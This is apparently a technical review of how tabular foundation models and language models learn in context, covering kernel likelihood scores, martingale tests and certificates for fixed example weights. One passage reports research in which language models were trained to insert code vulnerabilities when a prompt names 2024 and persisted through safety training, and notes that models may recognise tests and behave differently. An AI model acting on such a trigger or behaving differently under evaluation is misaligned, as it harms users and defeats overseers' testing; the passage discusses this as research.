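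The average is also sensitive to extreme answers, so a few very wrong ones may be enough to decide a comparison. In two dimensions, the same model averages −0.1 under the Matérn 1½ kernel and −446 under the squared exponential. The second figure corresponds to a root-mean-square distance of about 30 standard deviations from the mean.

### Shifting the bias by fine-tuning

Akata and colleagues then tried to change the bias. They added small sets of weights to the models and trained them on one-dimensional functions from the squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 8, under which the models' answers had been least likely. They used two methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce the correct labels, and reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers with small errors. Both methods brought the error on new functions closer to that of Gaussian process regression. The table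 gives the average log-likelihood of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers under the kernel used for fine-tuning, after 2,000 steps.

| Source of the test functions | Original model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Matérn ½ | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

The researchers conclude that both methods shift the bias towards smooth functions. But a higher likelihood under a smooth kernel can also mean that the answers have become more accurate. Moving an answer from 0.3 to 0.15 away from the mean raises its log density by 3.4 when the standard deviation is 0.1, but by only 0.14 when it is 0.5, so the same improvement raises the likelihood more under a narrower distribution. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model, its answers became more likely under all the kernels, which they attribute to less noisy predictions.

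The second row of the table is more informative. A model that had adopted the squared exponential prior would also apply it to rough functions, so its answers on them would become more likely under that kernel. This happened with reinforcement learning, but after supervised fine-tuning the answers on rough functions fitted the kernel worse than before. Akata and colleagues suspect that the model memorised features of its training data during supervised fine-tuning. The table supports this to the extent that it shows supervised fine-tuning did not produce a general preference for smooth functions.

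### TabPFN and Gaussian process regression

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes on standard engineering test functions. The Gaussian processes used the default settings of one software package, which estimates how quickly the function varies along each input. The errors below are for functions of ten inputs with very little noise. Each is the median over 20 training sets, divided by the standard deviation of the labels, so always predicting the average label would give an error of about 1.

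| Function | Gaussian process, 100 examples | TabPFN, 100 examples | Gaussian process, 400 examples | TabPFN, 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 0.011 | 0.512 | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| Wing weight | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Ackley | 0.301 | 0.378 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| Dixon–Price | 0.442 | 0.427 | 0.279 | 0.162 |
| Rosenbrock | 0.459 | 0.379 | 0.337 | 0.105 |

On the Griewank function, the Gaussian process is almost exact with 100 examples, while TabPFN's error is 46 times as large. On the Rosenbrock function, TabPFN's error with 400 examples is less than a third of the Gaussian process's. These large differences in both directions show that TabPFN does not behave like a Gaussian process with this kernel, but errors alone don't show which prior it has. Applying the likelihood score to TabPFN's predictions would be more direct, provided the score first passed the control.

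The widths of the predictive distributions also give evidence about the prior. On a structural buckling problem with four inputs and 40 examples, Johnson and colleagues compared the 95% prediction intervals of TabPFN and a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's mean prediction was more accurate, with an error of 0.174 against TabPFN's 0.419. But its intervals averaged only 0.044 standard deviations of the labels wide, and many true values fell well outside them. TabPFN's intervals were about 15 times as wide and almost always contained the true value. After 40 examples, TabPFN still allowed for many functions that the fitted Gaussian process had practically ruled out.

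TabPFN's performance on sparse linear functions and noisy labels is another reason to doubt that a single smooth kernel describes it. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* reports that version 2 sometimes predicts better than the lasso even when the true function is sparse and linear, as the lasso assumes, and that it outperforms local averaging and smoothing methods on classification problems with many wrong labels. The prior behind version 2 mixes neural networks and decision trees, so it includes both smooth functions and functions with jumps. A mixture of several kinds of function, with weights that depend on D, would fit this behaviour better than one kernel.

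### How fine a pattern can the model follow?

Researchers can also describe a learner's assumptions by frequency. They draw training sets from sine waves of increasing frequency and measure how much of each wave the fitted function reproduces. Zheng and colleagues found that TabPFN's ability to fit high frequencies depends on the training set. *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) summarises their result as a link between this ability and the number of training examples for versions 2 and 2.5. Hollmann and colleagues had noticed that version 1 also fitted more complex functions when it had many examples.

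It is tempting to read this as a prior that adapts to the amount of data, but a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel shows the same effect. Let S(ω) be the kernel's spectral density, which measures how strongly functions from the prior vary at frequency ω. Let r be the number of examples per unit of input. Away from the edges of the data, the fitted function keeps approximately this share of a wave's amplitude:

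S(ω) / ( S(ω) + σ²/r )

More examples make σ²/r smaller, so the share rises at every frequency. With a squared exponential kernel, σ_f² = 1, ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the fitted function keeps about 27% of the amplitude of a wave that completes half a cycle per unit of input when there are two examples per unit. Under the same prior, it keeps about 78% with 20 examples per unit and 97% with 200.

To test whether TabPFN has a single fixed kernel, the researcher can also measure the share for several sizes of D and use the formula to solve for S(ω) each time. With a fixed kernel, the answers would agree. They might well disagree, because a good learner also estimates from D how rapidly the function varies. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) suggests that any such network has to do this, since the rate of variation determines how far away an example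 is still useful. It also finds that researchers can read the frequency from the networks' activations. In McCarter's plots, version 1 reproduced alternating labels less and less as the number of cycles increased, which is the direction the formula predicts for a prior with little weight on high frequencies.

### When predictions determine a prior

All these methods assume that some prior fits the model's behaviour. Whether such a prior exists depends on how the model's predictions for different training sets relate to one another.

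The central idea is exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence of observations does not depend on their order. With coin flips, for example, head–head–tail is as likely as tail–head–head. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti states that any infinite exchangeable sequence of flips behaves as if someone had first drawn a coin with an unknown bias and then flipped it repeatedly. The distribution from which the coin is drawn is the prior, and it is unique because it equals the distribution of the long-run share of heads. A learner with exchangeable predictions therefore acts as if it had this prior, whether or not it represents one internally.

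Identifying the prior can take many observations. In the earlier example, half the coins land heads 80% of the time and half 20% of the time. A smooth prior over all biases between 0 and 1, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 8/9, gives the same predictions at first. Under both priors, the probability of heads is 0.5 at the start, 0.68 after one head and 0.76 after two. They also agree after one head and one tail, so no training set with fewer than three flips can distinguish them. After three heads, the first prior gives 0.79 and the second 0.81. After 64 heads, they give 0.80 and 0.99, because the first prior contains no coin with a stronger bias than 80%. The very small training sets that make McCarter's plots easy to read may therefore be consistent with very different priors.

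Two priors can give the same mean prediction but different predictive distributions. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* gives an example with y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and one observation, y = 1 at x = (1, 1). Under a normal prior on the two weights, values near w = (0.5, 0.5) are most plausible. Under a prior that favors some weights being close to zero, one weight likely accounts for most of y. For a query at (1, −1), both priors give a mean prediction of 0, but the first gives a distribution with a single peak at 0 and the second gives one with a peak on each side of 0. If a model returns only the mean, its prediction for this query can't show which prior it reflects.

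The same paper recovers the prior by letting the model generate data. The procedure is:

1. Give the model a sequence of flips, or nothing at all.
2. Sample the next flip from its predictive distribution, add it to the sequence, and repeat many times.
3. Record the share of heads in the completed sequence.
4. Start again from step 1 and collect the shares from many runs.

The collected shares approximate the model's prior if it started with no data, or its posterior (the prior updated on the data) if it started with some. The method needs only the model's outputs. The paper tests it on a transformer pretrained on coins whose bias is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the correct prior is known to be uniform. The recovered prior was close to uniform, and the posterior recovered after 5 heads and 27 tails was close to the exact one.

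### The martingale condition

The martingale condition follows from exchangeability and is easier to test. Data sampled from a learner's own predictions contain no new information, so on average they should not change a prediction. In the two-coin example, the probability of heads after one head is 0.68. If another flip is sampled from this prediction, it will be heads with probability 0.68, which raises the prediction to 0.765, or tails with probability 0.32, which lowers it to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as the original prediction. If a learner's average differs from its original prediction, no prior over coins can account for its predictions.

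Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model a list of random observations, let it generate more, and checked whether early and late observations had the same average distribution. They also ran the procedure on a Bayesian model, and counted a result as a violation only if it fell outside the Bayesian model's range. Changing that model's prior hardly altered the range, because 50 observations outweigh any reasonable prior.

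With 50 coin flips and 25 generated ones, most of the models met the condition, and GPT-4 was the main exception. The models violated it more often with 100 generated flips. With 100 normally distributed numbers, all the models violated it except GPT-3.5, which deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it on a list of patients, described in words, with a symptom and a disease. In another coin-flip test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly as data was added than a Bayesian model's would. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

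That conclusion is too broad. The test assumes that order is irrelevant, but a language model has seen many lists in which order matters, such as daily temperatures. A Bayesian learner that allowed for trends would also fail the test. The results therefore rule out only priors under which the observations are exchangeable. Small error rates also matter more in long generated sequences. A model that strays from the pattern with a probability of 1% at each step will do so at least once in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this, so they concentrate on short sequences and remove outliers. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier.

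### Are the predictions of PFNs coherent?

TabPFN seems better placed, because it ignores the order of the training rows by design, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) notes. But ignoring the order of D is a weaker property than exchangeability, and version 1 illustrates the difference. Suppose all rows have identical features, so that only the labels matter, and call the two classes heads and tails. Because copying every training row equally often has no effect on the version 1 network, it gives heads the same probability, a, after two heads as after one. Let b be the probability of heads after one head and one tail. Starting from one head, the network gives the two possible orders of a further head and tail these probabilities:

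head then tail: (1 − a) a

tail then head: (1 − a) b

Exchangeability requires the two probabilities to be equal, so a must be either 1 or the same as b. For a sensible learner, a is greater than b but less than 1, because one head should make it more confident of heads than an even split does, but not certain. With a = 0.68 and b = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.22 and 0.16. Therefore no prior over coins can reproduce all the predictions of the version 1 network, however well pretraining went. A prior may still approximate them closely over a limited range of training sets.

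For other versions, the martingale condition gives a test that needs only three predictions at a query x and one at a second point x′. Let p be the predicted probability of class 1 at x′, and let f be the predicted probability of class 1 at x. Adding x′ to D with each possible label should leave the average unchanged:

f_D(x) = p · f_{D∪(x′,1)}(x) + (1 − p) · f_{D∪(x′,0)}(x)

This holds exactly only if an unlabelled x′ carries no information about the labelling rule. TabPFN's causal prior generates features and labels with the same program, so a small discrepancy would not prove that the predictions are incoherent. The wrapper could also cause a small discrepancy, because it rescales the features whenever D changes.

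Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, take only the first predictive distribution from TabPFN or TabICL, sample a label from it, and then update the distribution with a separate formula that satisfies the martingale condition. Repeating this many times gives an interval for a quantity such as the median label at x. They avoid TabPFN's own updates, citing Falck and colleagues' result on language models and the computation needed to rerun the network after every generated label.

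Nagler and Rügamer tested TabPFN on eight real datasets. They trained it on a fifth of the data and checked how often nominal 90% intervals for a high quantile contained the estimate from a model with much more data. The rate was between 79% and 99%, compared with 57% to 90% for the bootstrap, which refits the model on resampled training sets. The intervals are useful, but they don't reveal TabPFN's prior because, as the two researchers point out, the prior implied by their procedure depends on the added update formula as well as on the network.

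*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* uses TabPFN's own updates instead. Its method shuffles the rows of D, gives the network growing portions of the table, and measures how much the prediction at a query still changes. More data would change a prediction that reflects an unknown rule but not one that reflects known noise, so the method could help decide whether the uncertainty in McCarter's plots is epistemic. In the paper's experiments, the uncertainty estimates were accurate with 1,000 training rows.

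A learner with a coherent prior can still be wrong in a consistent direction, and that error is evidence about the prior. In *TabCUQ*, Shi, Liu and Guo (2026) separate the variation in predictions between small training sets from any difference between the average prediction and the truth. They used TabPFN 2.6 to predict how one mutation changes a protein's stability from 20 random training sets of 100 examples each. Six predictions were positive and 14 negative, while a model fitted to all 8,754 mutations gave a slightly negative value. They also frequently found a systematic error in simulations, where they knew the truth. On seven real tasks, 95% intervals that allowed only for the variation between training sets contained the reference value 61% to 84% of the time on average. Widening the intervals to allow for the systematic error raised this to between 97% and 100%.

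The systematic error is useful for studying the prior. For example, ridge regression pulls slopes towards zero, so the average of its fitted functions over many training sets is flatter than the true line. A researcher could choose a true function, draw many small training sets from it, average TabPFN's fitted functions and subtract the true function. Repeating this for lines, steps and waves would show which way the prior pulls each one, without assuming that the prior is a Gaussian process.

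## Does the model weigh its training examples in a fixed way?

Least squares, ridge regression, nearest-neighbour prediction and Gaussian processes with a fixed kernel have a common form. Each gives every training example a weight that depends only on the features, multiplies the labels by their weights and adds up the results:

f_{D,θ}(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ(x, X) yᵢ

Here X is the features of all the training examples, and b is an offset, usually zero. For the earlier training set (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and the query x = 5, the least-squares line through the origin gives the three labels weights of 5/14, 10/14 and 15/14, while single-nearest-neighbour prediction gives them 0, 0 and 1. Changing the labels can change both predictions, but it doesn't change these weights.

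The fixed-weight hypothesis is that a pretrained model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on those labels. It concerns how predictions respond to the training labels, whereas the weight measure of Akyürek and colleagues concerns how they respond to the query. A kernel smoother, which averages the labels with more weight on nearby examples, is linear in the labels even though its predictions usually follow a curve as x varies. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) treats softmax attention as a kernel smoother and shows that pretraining then amounts to learning how wide the kernel should be. If a tabular foundation model had fixed weights, a user could list them for any prediction and know exactly how correcting one label would change that prediction.

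The hypothesis that a model predicts weighted averages of its training labels has content only if the weights stay the same when the labels change, because any prediction between the lowest and highest training label equals some weighted average of the labels. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) explain in *Why do Random Forests Work?* that a regression tree predicts the average label of the training examples in one of its leaves, but the labels helped determine where the tree splits. According to *Treatment Effect Estimators as Weighted Outcomes* (2024), kernel regression has fixed weights only if its tuning parameter is also fixed.

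The same caution applies to tabular models. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of TabICL with an explicit kernel, so that every prediction is a visible weighted average of training labels. But the kernel compares representations that the network computed from the features and labels together, which leaves open whether the model weighs its training examples in a fixed way. The attention-weighted vote that Biloš and colleagues found in TabPFN version 2 leaves this open for the same reason.

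The theory of PFNs gives a reason to expect the weights to vary with the labels. For an ideal predictor, the labels are evidence about which program generated the table, so changing one label can change the weight of every other example. A Gaussian process with a known kernel and known noise is an exception, because the kernel, noise and inputs determine the weights regardless of the labels.

### Two house prices, singly and together

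Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, illustrate the alternatives with models that predict a house's price from nearby sales. With fixed weights, the location and the building determine how much each sale counts. In another model, the weights might also depend on the prices, so that an unusually high price counts for less if it is isolated than if neighbouring houses show the same pattern. One label (here, a sale price) then changes the influence of another, which Nguyen and colleagues call joint processing. A model could also transform each price separately, for instance by capping extreme values, and add up the results. Its response to a label would be non-linear, but no label would affect the influence of any other.

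A simple black-box test looks for joint processing by raising two prices, first one at a time and then together. If F is the prediction, the interaction is

F(both raised) − F(first raised) − F(second raised) + F(neither raised)

Suppose five houses sold for 300, 300, 300, 200 and 400 thousand dollars, and the test raises each of the first two prices by 300. Four simple rules give these changes in the prediction, in thousands of dollars:

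| Rule | First raised | Second raised | Both raised | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +60 | +60 | +120 | 0 |
| Average, with each price capped at 450 | +30 | +30 | +60 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | +100 | 100 |
| Average, with each price capped at one standard deviation above the mean | +46 | +46 | +119 | 26 |

One high price does not change the median but two do, so the median processes the labels jointly. The test correctly gives zero for the average and the fixed cap.

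The last rule shows how the test can mislead. Regression wrappers standardise the labels before passing them to the network, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A network that only capped each standardised label at 1 and averaged the results would therefore follow the last rule. It would treat every label separately, but raising one price changes the mean and standard deviation, and therefore the standardised values of all the other prices. The interaction is real for a user of the whole product, but it comes from the wrapper and is no evidence about θ. Even a network with fixed weights could fail the test if its offset b were not zero, because the wrapper multiplies the offset by the standard deviation of the prices.

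### A term that never changes a prediction

Differentiating the network itself seems to avoid the problem. Let g be the network's output before the wrapper converts it back to dollars, and let ỹᵢ be the standardised labels. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) writes out this step for TabPFN:

ỹᵢ = (yᵢ − ȳ) / s

where ȳ is the mean of the training labels and s their standard deviation. The derivative of g with respect to ỹᵢ is the model's sensitivity to label i. With fixed weights it equals aᵢ, whatever the labels are. The second derivatives

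Hᵢⱼ = ∂²g / ∂ỹᵢ ∂ỹⱼ

describe how the sensitivity to label i changes with label j, and for a fixed-weight formula they are all zero. It is tempting to conclude that non-zero second derivatives rule out fixed weights.

A derivative with respect to one standardised label measures what would happen if that label changed while the others stayed fixed, which never happens in use. The network only receives standardised labels, which always sum to zero and whose squares always sum to the same number r² (n or n − 1, depending on how the wrapper computes the standard deviation s). The possible label vectors therefore form a sphere, and changing one label alone would take the vector off it.

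Nguyen and colleagues construct a network for which this matters. They add one term to a fixed-weight formula:

g(ỹ) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ ỹᵢ + q ( Σᵢ ỹᵢ² − r² )

The five house prices standardise to 0, 0, 0, −1.58 and 1.58. Their squares sum to 5, which is r², so the added term is zero. The term is also zero for every other set of prices, so no experiment with real inputs could distinguish this network from one with fixed weights.

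The derivatives still differ. If q = 10, the sensitivity to the most expensive house is a₅ + 31.6 and the sensitivity to the cheapest is a₄ − 31.6. If the two houses swapped prices, the added amounts would also swap, as though the model had reweighted its examples. Every second derivative Hᵢᵢ is 20. A term such as q(Σᵢ ỹᵢ)², which is also zero for all standardised labels, would make the second derivatives between different labels non-zero too, and so make it look as though the model processed the labels jointly. Pretraining does not prevent such terms, because it never evaluates the network away from the sphere.

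### Two certificates

Nguyen and colleagues solve the problem with two numbers, which they call certificates. Each is exactly zero for every model of a certain kind, so a non-zero value rules that kind out. The calculation has four steps.

1. **Differentiate twice.** Compute the matrix H of second derivatives at the observed labels. With n training examples, it has n rows and n columns.
2. **Keep only movements along the sphere.** A small change in the labels stays on the sphere if it leaves their sum unchanged and is perpendicular to the current label vector. The matrix P = I − 11ᵀ/n − ỹỹᵀ/r² removes the rest of any change (1 is a vector of ones). Applying it on both sides gives PHP.
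3. **Subtract the average curvature.** A straight step of length δ along the sphere's surface ends slightly outside it, where the squared length is r² + δ². In the constructed network, the added term then equals qδ², and second derivatives measure exactly such terms. The excess is the same in every direction, so subtracting the average curvature removes it:

   T = PHP − [ tr(PHP) / (n − 2) ] P

The first certificate, A_T, is the size of T, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
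4. **Subtract what separate transformations could produce.** If a model transforms each label on its own, only the diagonal of its H can be non-zero, apart from terms that the earlier steps remove. Find the diagonal matrix that comes closest to T once steps 2 and 3 are applied to it, and subtract the result from T. The second certificate, X_sep, is the size of the remainder.

For the constructed network, H is 2q times the identity matrix, so PHP is 2qP. Its trace is 2q(n − 2), so step 3 leaves T = 0. Nguyen and colleagues prove that T is also zero for every smooth function that matches a fixed-weight formula on the sphere. A non-zero A_T therefore rules out fixed weights. A non-zero X_sep also rules out separate transformations, which leaves joint processing. Step 4 cannot simply check whether the off-diagonal entries of T are zero, because P mixes the standardised labels, none of which can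 change without the others.

They ran the calculation on three artificial functions with 256 labels and known behaviour.

| Artificial function | Size after step 2 | A_T | X_sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights plus a term that is always zero | 38.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate transformations | 9.7 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Joint processing | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The zeros are exact up to rounding error. Before the correction in step 3, the function with fixed weights has by far the largest curvature of the three. A nonzero certificate can rule out fixed weights or separate treatment of labels, but a value of zero would not prove that a model has either property. X_sep needs at least five training examples, because with fewer, separate transformations can usually reproduce any T.

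### Five public models

Nguyen and colleagues applied the certificates to regression with TabICLv2, TabPFN versions 2.6 and 3, Google's TabFM, and TabDPT, which was pretrained on real tables. They used one synthetic dataset and three public ones, with 256 training examples each. For every model and dataset, they measured the curvature for three training sets and four queries.

A_T was non-zero in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so none of the models weighs its training examples in a fixed way. None can therefore be equivalent to least squares, nearest-neighbour regression with a set number of neighbours, or a Gaussian process with one fixed kernel, even if its curves look very similar to theirs.

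X_sep was also non-zero throughout. To make the sizes comparable, the researchers divided X_sep² by A_T². This ratio is the share of the corrected curvature that separate transformations cannot produce.

| Model | Synthetic | kin8nm | superconduct | pol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 86% | 77% | 57% | 32% |
| TabPFN-3 | 89% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 84% | 77% | 76% | 57% |
| TabFM | 92% | 83% | 70% | 25% |
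| TabDPT | 45% | 44% | 50% | 24% |

The share averages 63%. Every model has its lowest share on pol, so the amount of joint processing depends on D as well as θ. In the two models checked, the share declines slightly as the training set grows from 128 to 512 rows.

Correcting for the average curvature removed only 1.5% of the squared curvature. The uncorrected test is still flawed, but the correction was needed to show that the flaw barely affects the results for these five networks.

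McCarter's experiment with repeated rows showed that an architecture can force a response whatever the model's weights are. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues compared each trained model with 12 copies whose weights they had replaced with random ones. A_T was non-zero in the untrained copies too, so departing from fixed example weights requires no training. However, the share due to joint processing was at least 29% for every query to a trained model on the two datasets they compared, and at most 3.4% for any query to an untrained copy.

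So an untrained copy behaves almost as if it transformed each label separately and added the results. This may be because random weights spread attention thinly over many examples. To test this, the researchers sharpened the attention in random copies of two architectures until it was as concentrated as in the trained networks. The share rose to 16% for TabICLv2 and only 0.4% for TabPFN-2.6, so concentrated attention alone does not explain the effect of training.

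### How good an approximation are fixed weights?

To measure how wrong the fixed-weight formula is in practice, which a share of curvature does not measure, Nguyen and colleagues kept the features fixed and drew 300 new sets of labels from approximately the same task. They did this by adding fresh noise for the synthetic data and resampling a tree model's errors for the real data. They fitted one set of weights to a model's predictions for 210 of these label sets, then used those weights to predict the model's output for the other 90.

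Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fixed weights explained a median of 72% of the variation in the predictions, with a range of 93% to 99% on the synthetic data and 57% to 75% on the real data. The synthetic result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the noise there is small and almost any smooth function is nearly linear over small changes. Shuffling the labels among the training examples, instead of adding noise to them, lowered the median to 48%. Shuffling destroys the relation between features and labels, so we would expect a model that infers the task from the labels to change its weights. A list of weights is therefore more useful for predicting the effect of small corrections to the labels than the effect of large changes.

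Rejecting fixed weights does not show what the models do instead. Nguyen and colleagues built one simple rule with joint processing, which weights examples by their distance from the query and by how far their labels lie from the mean. The rule fit the predictions of three of the models very poorly, with a median R² of 0.02.

The certificates also don't show that joint processing makes predictions better. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers on functions from a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and normally distributed noise. The ideal predictor for this task gives the training examples fixed weights, but the trained networks' sensitivities changed when the labels did. In this case, the variation can only be an approximation error.

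They then replaced 15% of the noise with outliers, a case in which a good predictor should discount extreme labels. A network that could respond only linearly to the labels had nearly twice the squared error of an ordinary transformer, 0.0388 against 0.0198. But a network whose attention could not depend on the labels had an error of only 0.0215, even though joint processing accounted for about 9% of its corrected curvature, compared with 24% in the ordinary transformer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from transforming each label separately. We don't yet know whether the five public models need joint processing for their accuracy.

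### Predictions, gradients and internals

These experiments required different amounts of access. The fixed-weight approximation needs only predictions, as does a repaired version of the two-price test. In the repaired version, every comparison uses labels with the same mean and standard deviation, so each small change involves several labels. The two changes must also be at right angles. Keeping the labels on the sphere defined by that mean and standard deviation pulls them back by an amount proportional to the squared length of the change. For changes at right angles, the squared lengths add, so the pull cancels when the researcher compares the four predictions.

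Nguyen and colleagues ran this test on the complete predictions of three of the packages, averaging over several passes. The interactions were 44 to 16,900 times as large as those of control functions with fixed weights. This rules out fixed weights for the complete predictions, but it doesn't rule out separate transformations, because each change moves several labels.

The wrapper could also contribute to the interactions. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5, which was not among the five models, by default uses the original labels in some passes and power-transformed labels in others. The older documentation for the TabPFN regressor lists the same default. The shape of the power transformation depends on all the labels, so the transformation can create interactions by itself. A user can avoid this by choosing a single pass with untransformed labels.

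The researchers computed the certificates using gradients, which requires the model's weights and code that can differentiate the network twice. The fast attention routines in the released packages cannot do this. But A_T and X_sep depend only on predictions for standardised labels, so they can also be estimated without gradients, using three nearby predictions to estimate the curvature along any direction on the sphere. When Nguyen and colleagues estimated curvature this way for four of the models, the results typically differed from the gradient calculation by about 5%. With 256 training examples, the matrix has 32,385 independent entries, so a researcher without gradients would need about 65,000 forward passes for each training set, and enough numerical precision to compare nearly equal outputs. With gradients, 256 columns of second derivatives are enough.

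Only the last experiment required access to the network's internals. A label can affect an attention step by changing the scores, which determine how much each example counts, or by changing the representations that the step combines. The researchers left the scores at their usual values but prevented derivatives from passing through them. The predictions stayed the same, while X_sep fell by 85% on average, ranging from 75% in TabDPT to 95% in TabPFN-2.6. Most of the measured interaction therefore passes through the attention scores.

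Black-box and mechanistic access thus differ by degree. Someone with only a prediction service can rule out fixed weights on the training examples, someone with gradients can establish joint processing with a manageable amount of computation, and someone who can edit the computation can trace where that processing occurs. The conclusions also differ in scope. Two networks with identical predictions for all standardised labels must have the same A_T and X_sep, regardless of architecture. The attention result could differ even between algebraically equivalent implementations of the same network, because Nguyen and colleagues note that these could divide the interaction differently between the scores and the representations.

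## Can the fitted functions reveal how the model computes them?

A model's predictions can refute a claim about its algorithm, as they did for fixed example weights. Predictions that match the claim are much weaker evidence for it, because two procedures can give the same answer for every training set and query but compute it through different steps.

Two different procedures can compute the same ridge regression prediction. For the earlier training set (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6), with a penalty of 1 and the query x = 5, one procedure multiplies the slope, 28/15, by 5. Another adds up the training labels with weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, without ever computing a slope. Both return 9.33, and their general versions also agree on any other data. A researcher who finds that a model predicts like ridge regression therefore knows which function it computes, but not whether it computes a slope internally.

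*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) gives a pair of tiny neural networks with the same property. Each has one input x and two hidden units, and uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

first network: 1 · ReLU(x) + 1 · ReLU(2x)

second network: 1.5 · ReLU(x) + 0.75 · ReLU(2x)

Two networks can compute the same function, 3 · ReLU(x), in different ways. For positive x, the hidden units of the first network might contribute x and 2x to the output, while those of the second contribute 1.5x each. No rescaling or reordering of the units turns one network into the other. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) reports that in two-layer linear networks, the weights and hidden representations can even change continuously while the output stays the same. Such changes still matter in practice, partly because they alter the network's sensitivity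 to noise.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate what an experiment can establish about a mechanism. They compare the true mechanism with the most similar one that would make a claim false, and calculate how much evidence each trial gives, on average, for distinguishing the two. If that average is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. In one example, a network with feedback loops and a one-way chain have exactly the same output probabilities two steps after any input, so only setting the input and reading that output gives no evidence about which one is producing it. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

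### Four complaints about behavioural evidence

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against relying on outputs. They say that good test results predict good performance in use only if the model has the right internal mechanism, which behavioural evaluation cannot identify. They focus mainly on language models and benchmark scores, and some of their four complaints apply more than others to a researcher who designs training sets to answer a particular question.

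Benchmark questions may have leaked into the pretraining data (contamination), and once most models score near the top, the benchmark no longer distinguishes them (saturation). Neither problem affects purpose-built training sets much, since a researcher can always draw new points and a curve has no maximum score. Contamination is still possible for language models, whose pretraining text contains many familiar number sequences, and for tabular models pretrained partly on real tables.

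The second complaint is that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute differently, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. Here "identical" must mean identical on the tested inputs, because a shortcut that never changes an answer on any input isn't brittle. A better choice of inputs can expose the shortcut. For example, the parity of only five out of ten inputs would expose a learner that merely counts ones. Outputs can't distinguish procedures that agree on every input, such as the two versions of ridge regression, but that difference can't cause a wrong prediction unless someone modifies the network.

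Barez and colleagues also point out that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nothing in TabPFN's pretraining rewards behaving differently during a test, because the loss measures accuracy the same way on every synthetic table. Its predictions on very small tables can be unrepresentative, as the fingerprint column shows, but not because it detects a test. The concern is more serious for a language model used as a function generator, since a bare list of number pairs hardly resembles ordinary use and the model might recognise it as a test.

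Their last complaint is that behavioural tests give no fine-grained control, which applies fully to black-box probing. A plot can show that predictions depend on the order of columns or classes, but not which weights are responsible. Biloš and colleagues traced TabPFN version 2's dependence on column order to a matrix of positional weights. When they set the matrix to zero, the order of the feature pairs that the network processes together no longer mattered, and average accuracy stayed at 0.854. They could not have made this repair without access to the weights. But they removed the dependence on class order with a wrapper, which runs the model once per class to predict only whether the query belongs to that class. On 21 datasets with more than two classes, renumbering the classes then never changed a prediction, and accuracy did not fall.

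### Equal accuracy, different readouts

Biloš and colleagues provide the best test case for the second complaint, because they studied three models with nearly the same benchmark accuracy. On 49 classification datasets, TabPFN version 2 had an average accuracy of 0.854, Mitra 0.860 and TabICLv2 0.864. For each model, they looked for a surrogate rule, a simple rule that closely reproduces the model's predictions, whether or not the model computes them that way.

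The rule for TabPFN version 2 is a vote. The network has 12 layers, numbered from 0, and at layer 9 the attention from each query suddenly concentrates on a few training rows. If αᵢₕ is the attention that head h gives to training row i, and H is the number of heads, the rule predicts class c with probability

p(c) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵢ αᵢₕ · [1 if yᵢ = c, otherwise 0]

For instance, if 70% of the attention goes to red rows, the vote gives red a probability of 70%. The same rule came closest for Mitra. For TabICLv2, Biloš and colleagues instead averaged the final-layer representations of the training rows in each class and assigned the query to the class with the nearest average.

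They called a surrogate rule faithful if it met four conditions:

- Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
- It picks the same class as the model often enough for a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of at least 0.8.
- It survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network the rule names.

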